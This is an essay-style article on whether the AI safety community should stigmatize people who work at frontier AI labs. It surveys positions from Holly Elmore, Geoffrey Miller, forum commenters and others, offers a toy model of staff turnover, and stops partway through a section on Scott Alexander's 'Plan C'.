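# Should the AI safety community stigmatize people who work at frontier AI labs?

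## What stigma means here and how the dispute arose

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, forum writers and campaigners concerned with catastrophic AI risk. Many of them have friends who work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, and they disagree about how to treat those friends. Some want people who take these jobs to lose standing and be excluded socially. Others want to keep lab employees as colleagues, informants and allies. The disagreement is nearly as old as the labs, though for years few people argued about it in public.

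The dispute became personal in November 2025. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written at length about how AI might seize power, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. On 3 November, Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He wrote in the same post that such technology had a double-digit percentage chance of "destroying the entire future of the human species", and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in that outcome. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied on Twitter with one word, "Sellout." In *Read "The moral critic of the AI industry"*, Elmore later relayed the reaction of the journalist Mordechai Rorvig, who at first felt that Carlsmith deserved some understanding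 but then wondered whether that was too forgiving.

The labs that come up most in the dispute are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic, and Google DeepMind (which makes Gemini). Each employs people for both capabilities work, which is research or engineering that mainly makes AI models more powerful, and safety work, which aims to reduce the harm AI could do.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. It gave AI safety much of its early money and staff, and lab employees and their critics still meet at its conferences and on its forum. The rationalists are the community around another forum, LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and where much of the argument about AI risk began. PauseAI campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development through lawful protest and lobbying. StopAI is a separate group that uses civil disobedience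 against AI companies. Elmore came to the pause campaign from EA, so she knew who she was attacking. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a 2026 podcast episode, she told Liron Shapira that Carlsmith was "an extremely beloved EA character".

### Six ways to respond to a lab employee

People on both sides often defend one response to a lab employee while attacking a different one. Six come up, in rough order of severity:

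1. Criticizing the argument: disputing the reasons someone gives for working at a lab.
2. Advising against the job: telling a person not to take it, or to quit.
3. Withholding praise and platforms: not congratulating the person, not inviting them to speak, not advertising the vacancy.
4. Moral condemnation: saying that the person does wrong by working there.
5. Ending friendship: dropping the person from one's private life.
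6. Harassment: threats, stalking, intimidation or violence.

Stigma here means a shared judgement that a kind of work discredits the person who does it, which lowers that person's standing. If one campaigner calls Carlsmith a sellout, that is condemnation, and it becomes stigma only if enough of his peers agree. People usually show stigma by withholding praise. The praise for Carlsmith provoked Elmore, who told Shapira that she "could not stand" the congratulations under Carlsmith's post. Social distancing means refusing friendship, invitations or collaboration because of someone's work, and a community can think poorly of a job for years without going that far.

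Many people accept one of these responses and reject the next. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attacks the argument. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026), he calls the company's communications slimy and says its leaders do not act sensibly by their own standards. But he has no confident answer on whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if one expects to do it more safely than the competition.

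Advice can also come without contempt. In a 2022 thread on the EA Forum, one participant resolved to tell capabilities researchers that their work is very harmful while staying cordial with them. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an appeal to staff at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies, begs them to quit and calls them smart enough to see through their employers' promises.

A commenter on the EA Forum post *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* went much further. The commenter would respect a capabilities researcher less and would not want one as an EA "member in good standing" without a very good reason, but was still open to trade and occasional advice.

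Elmore condemns people by name and thinks prison would be just for those who knowingly impose this risk on everyone. But she thinks it should come through something like an international tribunal, and told Shapira that she would want it "to be not vigilante justice". After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a critic blamed PauseAI's rhetoric. Elmore answered that the organization had never called for violence and strictly policed its members on the issue.

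The list is only roughly in order, because people can skip a step. The poster who started the 2022 thread did not want to meet people at parties and pretend that their work wasn't frightening. Someone could avoid such parties out of fear alone, without judging anyone's character.

Believing that employees should quit doesn't commit someone to shunning those who stay. Scott Alexander, a rationalist blogger, coined the label SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for a view he opposes. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) summarizes it as the view that employees who believe their company is being reckless with the world should quit immediately, then explain the danger to the media and governments. Neither step concerns how to treat a friend who stays. One commenter on *Please don't criticize EAs* defended unsolicited career advice by comparing it to telling someone not to drive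 drunk, and most people who give that warning stay friends with the driver. To conclude that employees who stay should be shunned, one must also assume that shunning changes what people do or that those who stay deserve it.

### Who the target is

A community that wanted to stigmatize lab work would have to decide whether to judge people by task or by employer. Judging by task would discredit people who do capabilities work but not those who do safety work. Elmore judges by employer. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* distinguishes by task, at least in its final form. After readers objected that it seemed to shield everyone at the labs, its author edited it to cover only people who work on safety there. Carlsmith's new job is clearly a target under the employer rule, but it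 is a target under the task rule only if shaping Claude's character counts as building the product.

A pretraining engineer seems like the easy case. Much of a model's raw ability comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, so both rules count against the job. Some people who do this sort of work match the critics' description. One commenter recalled meeting an Anthropic developer, at an EA conference party, who worked on capabilities, put the chance of doom at 50 percent, and did not seem to have thought much about safety.

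Jacob Coxon fits it less well. He spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that drew 159 million views, according to Newton (2026), *The AI safety vibe shift*. A stigma that outlasted the job would apply to one of the labs' most widely read critics. The judgement would make more sense if it lapsed when a person left.

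An interpretability researcher studies what goes on inside a model. This work could help catch dangerous behaviour early, but it can also help engineers build a better model. The task rule depends on the main effect of the work, which may not be clear for years. Job titles don't settle the question, because a company can label work "safety" when its primary result is revenue, as one commenter on the same EA Forum post pointed out. The commenter's example was the machinery for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The commenter considered it an additional fault to do capabilities work under a safety label.

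Elmore resolves the doubt against the researcher, arguing that the findings are more likely to serve capabilities. A participant in the 2022 thread who had argued against ostracism conceded four years later that the original poster had been closer to the truth. But the participant thought both of them should first have asked whether anyone could draw a clear line between alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) and capabilities research. If nobody can, the task rule fails for a large share of the safety staff it was supposed to protect.

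In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin charges that Anthropic lobbied against regulation and mostly did not support SB 1047, a California bill on liability for AI catastrophes. He also says that Jack Clark, who speaks for the company on policy, talks about alignment in public but differs little from OpenAI's lobbyists on extinction risk when he meets officials. If Samin is right, a lobbyist could do more damage than many engineers, and a rule about capabilities work would miss this because lobbyists don't train models. If he is wrong about a particular employee, that employee may be the reason a lab backs a good law. Outsiders mostly cannot tell, because they are not in the meetings. Samin asks Anthropic's staff to stop deferring to their chief executive on politics and think for themselves, which suggests he still hopes to persuade them.

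A former employee who still holds shares does no work for the lab but gains when it prospers. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, as all the co-founders had. In a comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a current employee describes a company match on such gifts of three to one on up to half of their equity for relatively early staff, and one to one on up to a quarter for later staff.

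So the shares that might discredit their owner also fund charity on a large scale. They are also hard to condemn without condemning two of EA's largest historical donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, because both were early investors in Anthropic. Critics usually make a narrower complaint, that equity biases people who judge whether a model is safe. That complaint applies much more to Carlsmith, who decided to accept equity for the time being, than to someone who left in 2023.

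### Attitudes from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, which helped it recruit people with altruistic motives. People in EA were already judging jobs, and that same year 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers adviser, published examples of harmful ones. The list, as a forum commenter later reproduced it, includes weapons research, factory farming, patent trolling and tax minimization for the super rich, but no AI research. A job at OpenAI was then something to aim for rather than a source of discredit. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

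Anthropic's founding in 2021 strengthened these ties. Its founders came mostly from OpenAI, several early employees were effective altruists, and Karnofsky, who is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in January 2025. For a young researcher in this community, working at a lab was an ordinary next step. When Anthropic recruited Vendrov in late 2022, his other offer was a short contract with OpenAI's governance team.

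The 2022 thread on the EA Forum shows the first real unease. Its author thought everyone in EA agreed that capabilities research was terrible, but kept meeting people at EA events who did it or sold AI products, and asked why none of them lost standing. The author argued for ostracizing them, comparing them to lobbyists for the nuclear arms industry, and partly blamed 80,000 Hours for advertising ordinary jobs at OpenAI. Most replies leaned against ostracism. One commenter said it would be a huge error to ostracize the safety-conscious people inside OpenAI and DeepMind. Another warned that the safety community was much the smaller of the two and might drive capabilities researchers away from alignment altogether. Another argument was that capabilities work was the best training for a later career in safety, though the author doubted that many people ever reached one.

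In 2023 the argument also became political. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, PauseAI was founded, and Elmore began organizing protests outside AI companies' offices in San Francisco. Around the same time, "selling out" had become a joke at EA parties. *Please don't criticize EAs* was a response to that joke, which its author had overheard and wanted to stop from turning serious. At another party, the author had been scolded just for saying "I work on AI", before they could explain that their work wasn't cutting-edge.

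Trust in OpenAI fell sharply in 2024, when several safety staff left and it emerged that the company had used non-disparagement terms to keep departing employees quiet. OpenAI partly retreated, but one commenter on *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* called this damage control until the company released people who had left earlier from their promises. Another concluded that someone at a lab might solve alignment and find that the people building the most powerful AI did not care enough to use the solution. That doubt weakens the usual justification for taking a safety job at a lab, and it doesn't depend on any claim about anyone's character.

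Open calls for stigma followed in 2025. Elmore says her "call-out phase" began with Carlsmith's announcement. She has since called out Daniela Amodei and the philosopher Amanda Askell, both at Anthropic, as well as people who don't work for a lab, including Yudkowsky and, at his own request, Shapira. Milder critics partly agreed with her. One reader of her page thought Carlsmith had probably made a bad decision but was not fully confident of it.

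By 2026 lab employees were voicing many of the critics' fears themselves. In July more than a thousand of them signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, which Mowshowitz endorsed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Coxon's resignation in September raised the harder question of whether employees should stay at all. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior safety researchers at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of his warning and kept their jobs.

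Alexander's case against SURA drew quick replies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argued that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a pause in which a company would move its staff to alignment and product work, so they could stop without quitting.

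Despite all this, critics stayed surprisingly friendly toward the people they criticized. When Anthropic's shares went on sale in November 2026, protesters gathered to demand a ban on AI that can build more capable AI, and one explained the awkwardness by saying "we actually like these people". Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, complained that the signs treated the company as an ally that needed chiding, and that a speaker who cried "shut it down!" hurried back to the microphone to explain that this did not mean Anthropic. In December, Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, expressed deep distaste for Alexander's position but insisted that he had not forgotten Alexander's virtues.

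No survey seems to have measured how many people in the community favour stigma. The 2022 thread's author had the impression that at least a fifth of EAs thought ordinary capabilities work was really terrible. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey, which Nolan cites, machine learning researchers' typical estimate of the odds of human extinction or something similarly severe was 5 percent, but that doesn't show how they would treat a colleague. Elmore's figure of 60 to 80 percent is for public support of PauseAI US's policies, not stigma. Forum comments are a poor substitute for a poll because people with strong views write most of them.

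## The case for lowering the status of frontier lab work

The case for stigma needs four premises:

1. Frontier lab work gravely endangers other people.
2. The people who do it care about their status.
3. A community can lower that status.
4. The gain from doing so exceeds the cost.

Even if lab work is terrible, shaming people for it could be useless or make things worse. So suppose for now that the work is as dangerous as its critics think.

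### Elmore: respect gives the labs cover

Elmore's argument in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025) is mostly about people outside the labs. She says the real harm of lab jobs is that they keep effective altruists from speaking out about AI danger, because some have signed nondisclosure agreements and others hope for a lab job, want to cooperate with people who have one, or trust their friends. In 2016 she thought it was good on balance to put safety people into OpenAI, but she changed her mind around the release of ChatGPT, when companies were clearly racing each other.

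Her main example of friendship silencing criticism is Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter. She told Shapira that she asked him when he would write about Anthropic dropping a version of its responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments about what it would do as its models became more dangerous. By her account, he answered, "When they have a minute to breathe." She compares him to a bank regulator who has an office in the bank and whose friends all work there. This is her account of a single exchange, and Mowshowitz has since attacked Alexander's case against SURA, so friendship hasn't silenced him even if it has softened him.

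She also thinks politeness protects the companies. When Shapira objected to guessing at people's motives in public, she answered that "the benefit of the doubt is what the AI industry depends on". She expects people to meet a humble question with a rehearsed answer about how long they have thought about AI safety, whereas an insult might make them examine themselves. Her own examples don't show insults having this effect. She called the policy writer Dean Ball a traitor in April 2026, for example, and he later took a job at OpenAI.

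By Elmore's account to Shapira, Yudkowsky objected to what calling out lab employees does to a movement. He compared it to executing prisoners of war, disliked what he called a woke dynamic of punishing people who won't help enforce a norm, and said he feared what she would do with power in his movement. Elmore replied that she was only using words to make people feel shame for something they were in fact doing. But Yudkowsky has a point about enforcement, because a stigma lasts only if people also disapprove of those who ignore it. Elmore's targets already include Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky himself, neither of whom works for a lab.

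Elmore's case depends on whether ties to the labs keep outsiders quiet, not on slowing the labs down. A commenter named Jason asked her what would happen if effective altruists left their lab jobs en masse and people from outside the movement replaced them. She expected almost nothing to change at the labs, but thought the safety movement would become clearer and less impotent. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who disagreed with her in the same thread, thought the pressure to keep quiet was stronger on people who want jobs in AI policy. He added that her argument works best as a reason for some effective altruists, not all, to keep their distance. That seems right, because a movement needs enough independent critics and can have them while other members stay friends with lab staff.

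Elmore also announced in *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* that she was leaving the EA Forum and would give "zero deference" to people's EA positions and connections.

### Miller: condemnation as a group defence

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks stigma could slow the whole AI industry. He wrote *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) for an Open Philanthropy contest about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever smart humans can, would arrive. He argued that moral stigma evolved, genetically and culturally, because it helps groups coordinate, enforce norms and fend off threats. If the public came to see AI research as evil, he argued, the industry would struggle to get talent, investment, suppliers and legal permission.

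The effect on talent matters most in deciding how to treat lab employees. Miller points out that researchers in controversial fields, such as behaviour genetics, have had decades to get used to hostility, and that those who remain are unusually stubborn. AI researchers, by contrast, are used to prestige. They could also move to well-paid jobs in gaming or cybersecurity, and he thinks most might. Investors would then treat AI like tobacco, banks and cloud providers would refuse its business, and governments could pass a ban much more easily.

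In 2023 he took no position on whether such a backlash would be good, but two years later he was calling for one. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025), a speech to American conservatives that he posted on LessWrong, demands strict regulation, treaties and "a global campaign to stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build ASI" (artificial superintelligence). In the comments he argued that stigma could work faster than law, because critics can reduce the prestige of a developer's job without waiting for an election, even if they can't take away the salary or shares.

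Miller made a separate argument about credibility in reply to Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares's essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) says that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment and take the danger less seriously. Miller replied that campaigners also have to condemn the people responsible. If they say that an industry is risking the lives of everyone's children but won't condemn its staff, ordinary people will conclude that they don't mean it. Miller's argument could hold even if no employee ever quits.

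But condemnation can also damage credibility. Kaj Sotala had expected to like Miller's speech, but complained that Miller demonized much of the AI safety community and named rationalists among the groups trying to destroy religion. Sympathetic conservatives might end up distrusting the people who had worked hardest on the risk.

The evolutionary argument proves less than Miller wants. Ostracism from a small band was frightening because the outcast had nowhere else to go, but a shunned lab employee has plenty of other company. His 2023 scenario, in which parents disown their children and landlords turn away tenants, also needs the general public to take part. The AI safety community can't impose those penalties by itself. The backlash had not reached investors by 2026, when Shapira put Anthropic's valuation at more than a trillion dollars, although Miller's forecast runs to 2043.

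### Narrower targets

Several people who argued with Miller on LessWrong wanted some stigma, but less than he did. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, supported stigma for people working on frontier development. He objected to Miller's phrase "anyone associated with building AGI/ASI" because it could cover engineers who make self-driving cars, or even people trying to stop AI. Miller largely agreed, and said that only those trying to build a "Sand God" needed heavy stigma. It is still unclear whether that includes the labs' safety teams, because a few months earlier Miller had listed them among the people to denounce.

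Others wanted to condemn the work but not the people doing it. In the thread under MIRI's essay, the commenter TsviBT was willing to call a person's work evil, and a company's goal among the evilest possible, but not to call a promising young researcher evil, because that would close off conversation and make it harder for the researcher to change course gradually. Miller accepted that he was polarizing things, but said that safety advocates had kept up friendly conversation with the labs for a decade and it hadn't worked.

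Ben Pace took a position between them. He believed that most people at the big AI companies were contributing to "the worst atrocity in human history", but he didn't think most of them were evil. He also worried that an apology can't undo the harm of wrongly marking someone as an outcast. He supported a stigma on the jobs and had taken his mother to protests, but he asked Miller for a guide to holding a firm moral line with people in one's social circle without "immediately blowing up all of your friendships". Refusing to congratulate a friend on a lab job or to advertise lab vacancies would come close to what he wanted.

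Drake, a commenter who works on capabilities at Anthropic, saw about a 25 percent chance that this work was a horrible mistake. He proposed condemning specific acts, such as a company going back on its commitments or a person hiding their beliefs to curry favour, instead of condemning people for their jobs. Outsiders can check whether a promise was broken more easily than whether someone's research is mainly safety work. But Drake's rule would excuse the kind of engineer Miller is worried about, who breaks no promises and helps to build something catastrophic.

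### Do lab employees care?

Matrice, another commenter on Miller's speech, doubted that ostracism could work on AI developers, because they mostly socialize with each other and with techno-optimists who like what they do. Matrice preferred boycotts, since far more people use the big technology companies' products than know anyone who builds AI. Miller thought it hopeless to ask hundreds of millions of people to give up Gmail or Windows. He wanted everyone who knows a developer personally to apply social pressure instead, which helps only if developers have enough friends who disapprove of their work.

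Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and is one of the intended targets, commented under Soares's essay that he doubted the tactic would be effective. The discussion had turned to Adolf Eichmann, and Barak, who lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, said that such comparisons did not make him want to talk to the people making them. According to a reply that quoted him, he had first written that he would consider ostracism by such people "a nice bonus". He is one person, and he was reacting to a Nazi comparison rather than to a slight loss of prestige.

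Still, his response fits what organizational researchers have long described. In *"How Can You Do It?"* (1999), Ashforth and Kreiner asked how people in "dirty work" manage to think well of themselves. The term covers jobs that society considers physically, socially or morally tainted, such as funeral director, bill collector and exotic dancer. Drawing on earlier studies of such occupations, they argued that outside contempt often leads workers to form a strong group culture. The group gives the work a nobler meaning, emphasizes its untainted parts, discounts critics and listens more to supporters.

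Frontier labs have most of what this requires: colleagues who share a mission, an account of why the work is necessary, and many outside admirers. But the paper builds a theory from other people's fieldwork, so it doesn't estimate how many workers quit or how many people never apply. Stigma could strengthen the loyalty of people already inside while deterring recruits who don't yet accept the group's justification for its work.

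Some employees care what this community thinks. Carlsmith published a long explanation of his move to Anthropic, addressed largely to people who shared his fears. He went anyway, but someone slightly less convinced might not have. The problem is that the community's good opinion matters most to employees who came from it, and they are more likely than their colleagues to worry about catastrophe.

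### Has stigma stopped a technology before?

Miller says public revulsion against chemical weapons and human cloning came before the bans on them and made those bans fairly easy. Chemical weapons are a more complicated case than this suggests. Fritz Haber, who led Germany's gas warfare programme in the First World War, received the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and governments went on making chemical weapons for decades. The stigma attached much more to the weapons than to the chemists who developed them. Human cloning was easy to give up because nobody depended on it. AI is different, since even Shapira, who supports a pause, says he would hate to go back to the AI of 2022.

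A commenter named Max asked Miller for other examples and suggested nuclear power and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Max acknowledged, though, that nuclear plants and bombs still exist and that few people look down on nuclear scientists or geneticists. When the US government wanted to slow some gain-of-function experiments in 2014, it paused their funding, and it lifted the pause three years later.

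The gene-editing scientist He Jiankui is a better example of a person being disgraced. After he announced in 2018 that he had helped create gene-edited babies, scientists around the world condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison. But his profession already agreed that what he had done was unacceptable, and the state was willing to punish him. AI researchers have no such agreement about frontier development.

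Miller replied to Max that political hostility had badly slowed behaviour genetics, evolutionary psychology and research on intelligence by scaring off students, cutting off government grants and keeping work out of leading journals. This is probably his best precedent, because the stigma fell on researchers themselves. He didn't say how much slower these fields became. These fields also depended on universities and public grants, where disapproving colleagues can block a career, while a company with paying customers and willing investors can ignore such colleagues.

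Knight, who argued with Miller in the comments on Soares's essay, pointed out that campaigns against nuclear weapons, tobacco and fossil fuels targeted companies, executives and politicians, so attacks on rank-and-file researchers are largely untested. Knight's one example of physicists shunning a colleague is discouraging, because they apparently turned on Edward Teller for testimony that helped cost Robert Oppenheimer his security clearance, not for his eagerness to build the hydrogen bomb.

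Miller also credits stigma with helping to end slavery and restrict landmines. Knight accepted that these examples had weakened his objection, but thought that harsh condemnation works only once most people already agree. Before then, he argued, calling someone evil forces onlookers to decide whether the accuser or the accused is the bad one, and they may pick the accuser. Miller replied that most people are already worried about AI but don't know that they are the majority. Knight himself cited a survey in which 55 percent of Americans agreed, and 12 percent disagreed, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But someone can hold that view and still admire people who work at Google DeepMind.

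### Who would leave, and who would replace them?

If stigma does drive some people out of the labs, its value depends on who leaves. In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Schneider, Brun and Weber used surveys, administrative labour-market data and a laboratory experiment to study who takes work seen as immoral and what it pays. Such work paid more in both the labour-market data, where the link is only a correlation, and the experiment, which supports a causal reading. The people who minded acting immorally the least were also more likely to end up doing it. The study doesn't cover AI labs, but if its pattern holds there, stigma would raise the labs' wage bill and leave them with less scrupulous staff.

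Micah, a commenter on Miller's 2023 essay, similarly worried that stigma would leave decisions about what to build to people who are comfortable working in secret.

An invented example shows the trade-off. A lab has 100 employees, and 40 of them worry about catastrophe. Stigma drives out 20 of those 40, and the lab hires 15 unworried people to replace them. It now has 95 employees, 5 percent fewer than before, but the worried share has fallen from 40 percent to about 21 percent.

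Whether the stigma makes the world safer depends on how much good the worried employees were doing. Suppose every employee adds one unit of danger by helping to build the product, and every worried employee also removes *k* units by doing safety research, arguing for caution or warning outsiders. Total danger then goes from 100 − 40*k* to 95 − 20*k*. It falls only if *k* is less than 0.25, meaning that a worried employee removes less than a quarter of the danger that one employee adds.

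Changing the assumptions about hiring moves that threshold a long way:

| Invented case, after 20 worried employees leave | Staff | Worried share | Stigma reduces danger if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 unworried people replace them at once | 95 | 21% | 0.25 |
| 15 replacements, of whom 6 are worried | 95 | 27% | 0.36 |
| 15 unworried replacements arrive after six months (first-year average) | 87.5 | 23% | 0.63 |
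| Nobody replaces them | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |

Stigma looks much better if talent is scarce or hiring is slow. It also looks better if the people who leave were unusually productive, which the model doesn't account for because it counts everyone equally. If they go to a rival lab, most of the benefit disappears. Elmore would set *k* close to zero for lab safety staff, because she thinks their presence barely changes what the companies do. With *k* that low, even a 5 percent reduction is worth having. The model leaves out Elmore's main concern, how freely people outside the labs speak, as well as the friendships and inside information that a community might lose by shunning people.

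The labs' high salaries are some evidence that good researchers are scarce. Objecting to Elmore, a commenter named Oscar asked why the companies pay so much if these employees aren't really helping. Will Aldred answered that the employees could be useless for safety and still help build a lucrative product. If so, losing them would hurt the business, as Miller hopes. But a company that can pay such salaries can also pay more to keep people whose friends disapprove, and it will have less need to do so as AI does more of its research.

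## Whether taking or keeping a lab job can be justified

Even if stigma worked, it would be unfair to people who had done nothing wrong. Some people join a dangerous project to make it less dangerous. Carlsmith went to work on Claude despite fearing where such technology could lead. Whether he deserves blame depends on how good his reasons were and how carefully he weighed them.

### Reasons for taking the job

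People who defend safety jobs at labs usually say that safety research needs frontier models, that someone worse would otherwise take the job, that careful people can shape a company's decisions, or that a careful lab in the lead is better than a careless one.

Access to models is the simplest of these. Anyone can study a model that a company has released for download, but usually only a lab's own staff can look inside its newest models or change how it trains them. Nobody outside Anthropic can decide what character Claude should have, so Carlsmith could not have done his new job anywhere else.

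The usual objection is that safety work also helps a lab scale up. Remmelt Ellen argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer in some ways, but it also sells better, and the sales pay for a larger model. This objection is stronger against some kinds of safety work than others. Testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen adds little to its commercial value, while training it to be helpful adds a lot.

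*So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025) warns that safety work can also be used to excuse scaling. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that, on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, Daniela Amodei told the audience at the Nasdaq that the company differed from other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture. The company's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A good safety team makes it easier to accept a company that both promises safety and warns of such risks. But this reassurance does harm only if it is false, so the objection depends on how dangerous the company remains with its safety team in place.

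If a pretraining engineer can defend the job by saying that a replacement would do the same damage, then by the same reasoning a safety researcher does little good by taking a post that an equally good candidate would quickly fill. The claim that someone worse would take the job is weakest for the most talented people. Small teams have often made the important advances, sometimes by following ideas that were unpopular until they worked, and much of the industry invested heavily in chatbots only after OpenAI had shown what they could do. An engineer who might make the next such advance can't assume that someone else would make it just as soon.

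Influence over the company is harder to judge from outside. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic, distinguishes three requirements for developing advanced AI safely: learning how to build more capable AI safely, measuring how risky a given step is, and being able to hold back when safety demands it. The essay is about the third, and he writes that he is speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. So an employee can argue publicly for restraint, but this doesn't show that the company will listen.

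OpenAI's record is discouraging on this point. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Anthropic may be better, but Nolan's sources, who include three former employees, said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. It now has more than 5,000 employees, and one careful person could expect to have much less influence there in 2026 than in 2021.

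### Pay, colleagues and judgement

Employees who rely on any of these reasons have to judge their own usefulness, and critics doubt that they can do so fairly. In a letter to former colleagues at Anthropic in late 2026, Shaya Zarkesh argued that their pay and the people around them bias their judgement.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes one way this might happen. Some people want status, and talk themselves into believing that they must build superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. Others sincerely want to help humanity but work alongside them. Through conformity and what the essay calls "belief osmosis", this second group also becomes reluctant to support efforts to stop, even by signing a public statement. The essay admits that this is oversimplified and that most people fall between the two types. It proposes a mechanism but doesn't measure how many employees have changed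 their minds this way.

Money makes the problem worse, because an employee with shares stands to lose a fortune if the company stops. Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion. Critics have biases too, since a campaigner who decided the labs were doing fine would lose friends and perhaps a job. But the employee usually has more money at stake and is helping to impose the risk.

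A biased belief is less trustworthy, but it can still be true. Bias also hasn't stopped some lab employees from seeing the danger. Hubinger and Marks, the two senior researchers who backed parts of Coxon's warning, were working at Anthropic when they did so. I expect bias to distort what employees conclude about their own jobs more than what they believe about AI, which is a narrower effect than critics sometimes suggest. A new recruit could guard against it by writing down, before receiving any shares, what the company would have to do to make them quit, and giving the list to a friend who owns no shares.

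### 80,000 Hours and its job board

The careers adviser 80,000 Hours rates lab jobs as "it's complicated" in its review. It says that such a job may be the best thing some readers could do, but warns that some roles may be very harmful.

The advantages it lists include many roles' potential to reduce AI risk, skills and connections for a career in the field, and the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance, security and standards. The drawbacks are fierce competition for places, the risk of contributing to harmful AI, and stress, especially from having to keep checking whether one's role does harm. This seems like reasonable advice, but it leaves the checking to the employee, whose judgement may be getting worse.

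The organization also has to decide which jobs to advertise. In July 2024, after the news about OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, called on it to remove OpenAI from its job board altogether. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, also expressed a loss of confidence in OpenAI on existential safety, but replied that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. The board had already dropped the OpenAI roles less closely connected to safety, and would keep those that involved working directly on safety or security.

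This partly addressed the 2022 forum thread's complaint about the board, but it did not satisfy people who judge by employer. Arnold and Barnes largely agreed about OpenAI's conduct, but disagreed about whether the board could still justify advertising a useful role there. Many readers will take a listing on a movement's own job board as encouragement, whatever the board's stated policy. But anyone who wants to work at OpenAI can easily find its vacancies elsewhere, so removing them from the board would mainly have expressed disapproval.

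### Plan A, Plan C and SURA

Drake, the Anthropic employee who works on capabilities, saw about a 25 percent chance that this work was a horrible mistake. If one simply weighs expected benefits against expected harms, the work is acceptable only if the good it does in the other 75 percent of cases is more than a third as large as the harm. When the harm is human extinction, almost the only good large enough is preventing an extinction that would otherwise have happened, which is why the claim about a careful lab in the lead matters so much.

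Anthropic's founders relied on a version of this argument when they left OpenAI. They left mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that the company's strategy is deeply flawed, but acknowledges that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed".

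Alexander defended the careful lab in *Against SURA* (2026). In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he defines SURA as the view that stopping is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". As he describes it, SURA holds that companies that take the alignment problem seriously, which he calls "alignment-pilled", must stop regardless of what their rivals do. It also holds that alignment-pilled employees should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than the others, and that alignment-pilled countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries race on.

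Alexander prefers what he calls Plan A, working for a global pause. Plan C is his name for what remains if that fails. Vitalik Buterin summarizes it in four steps:

1. Alignment-pilled companies race to widen their lead over the others.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

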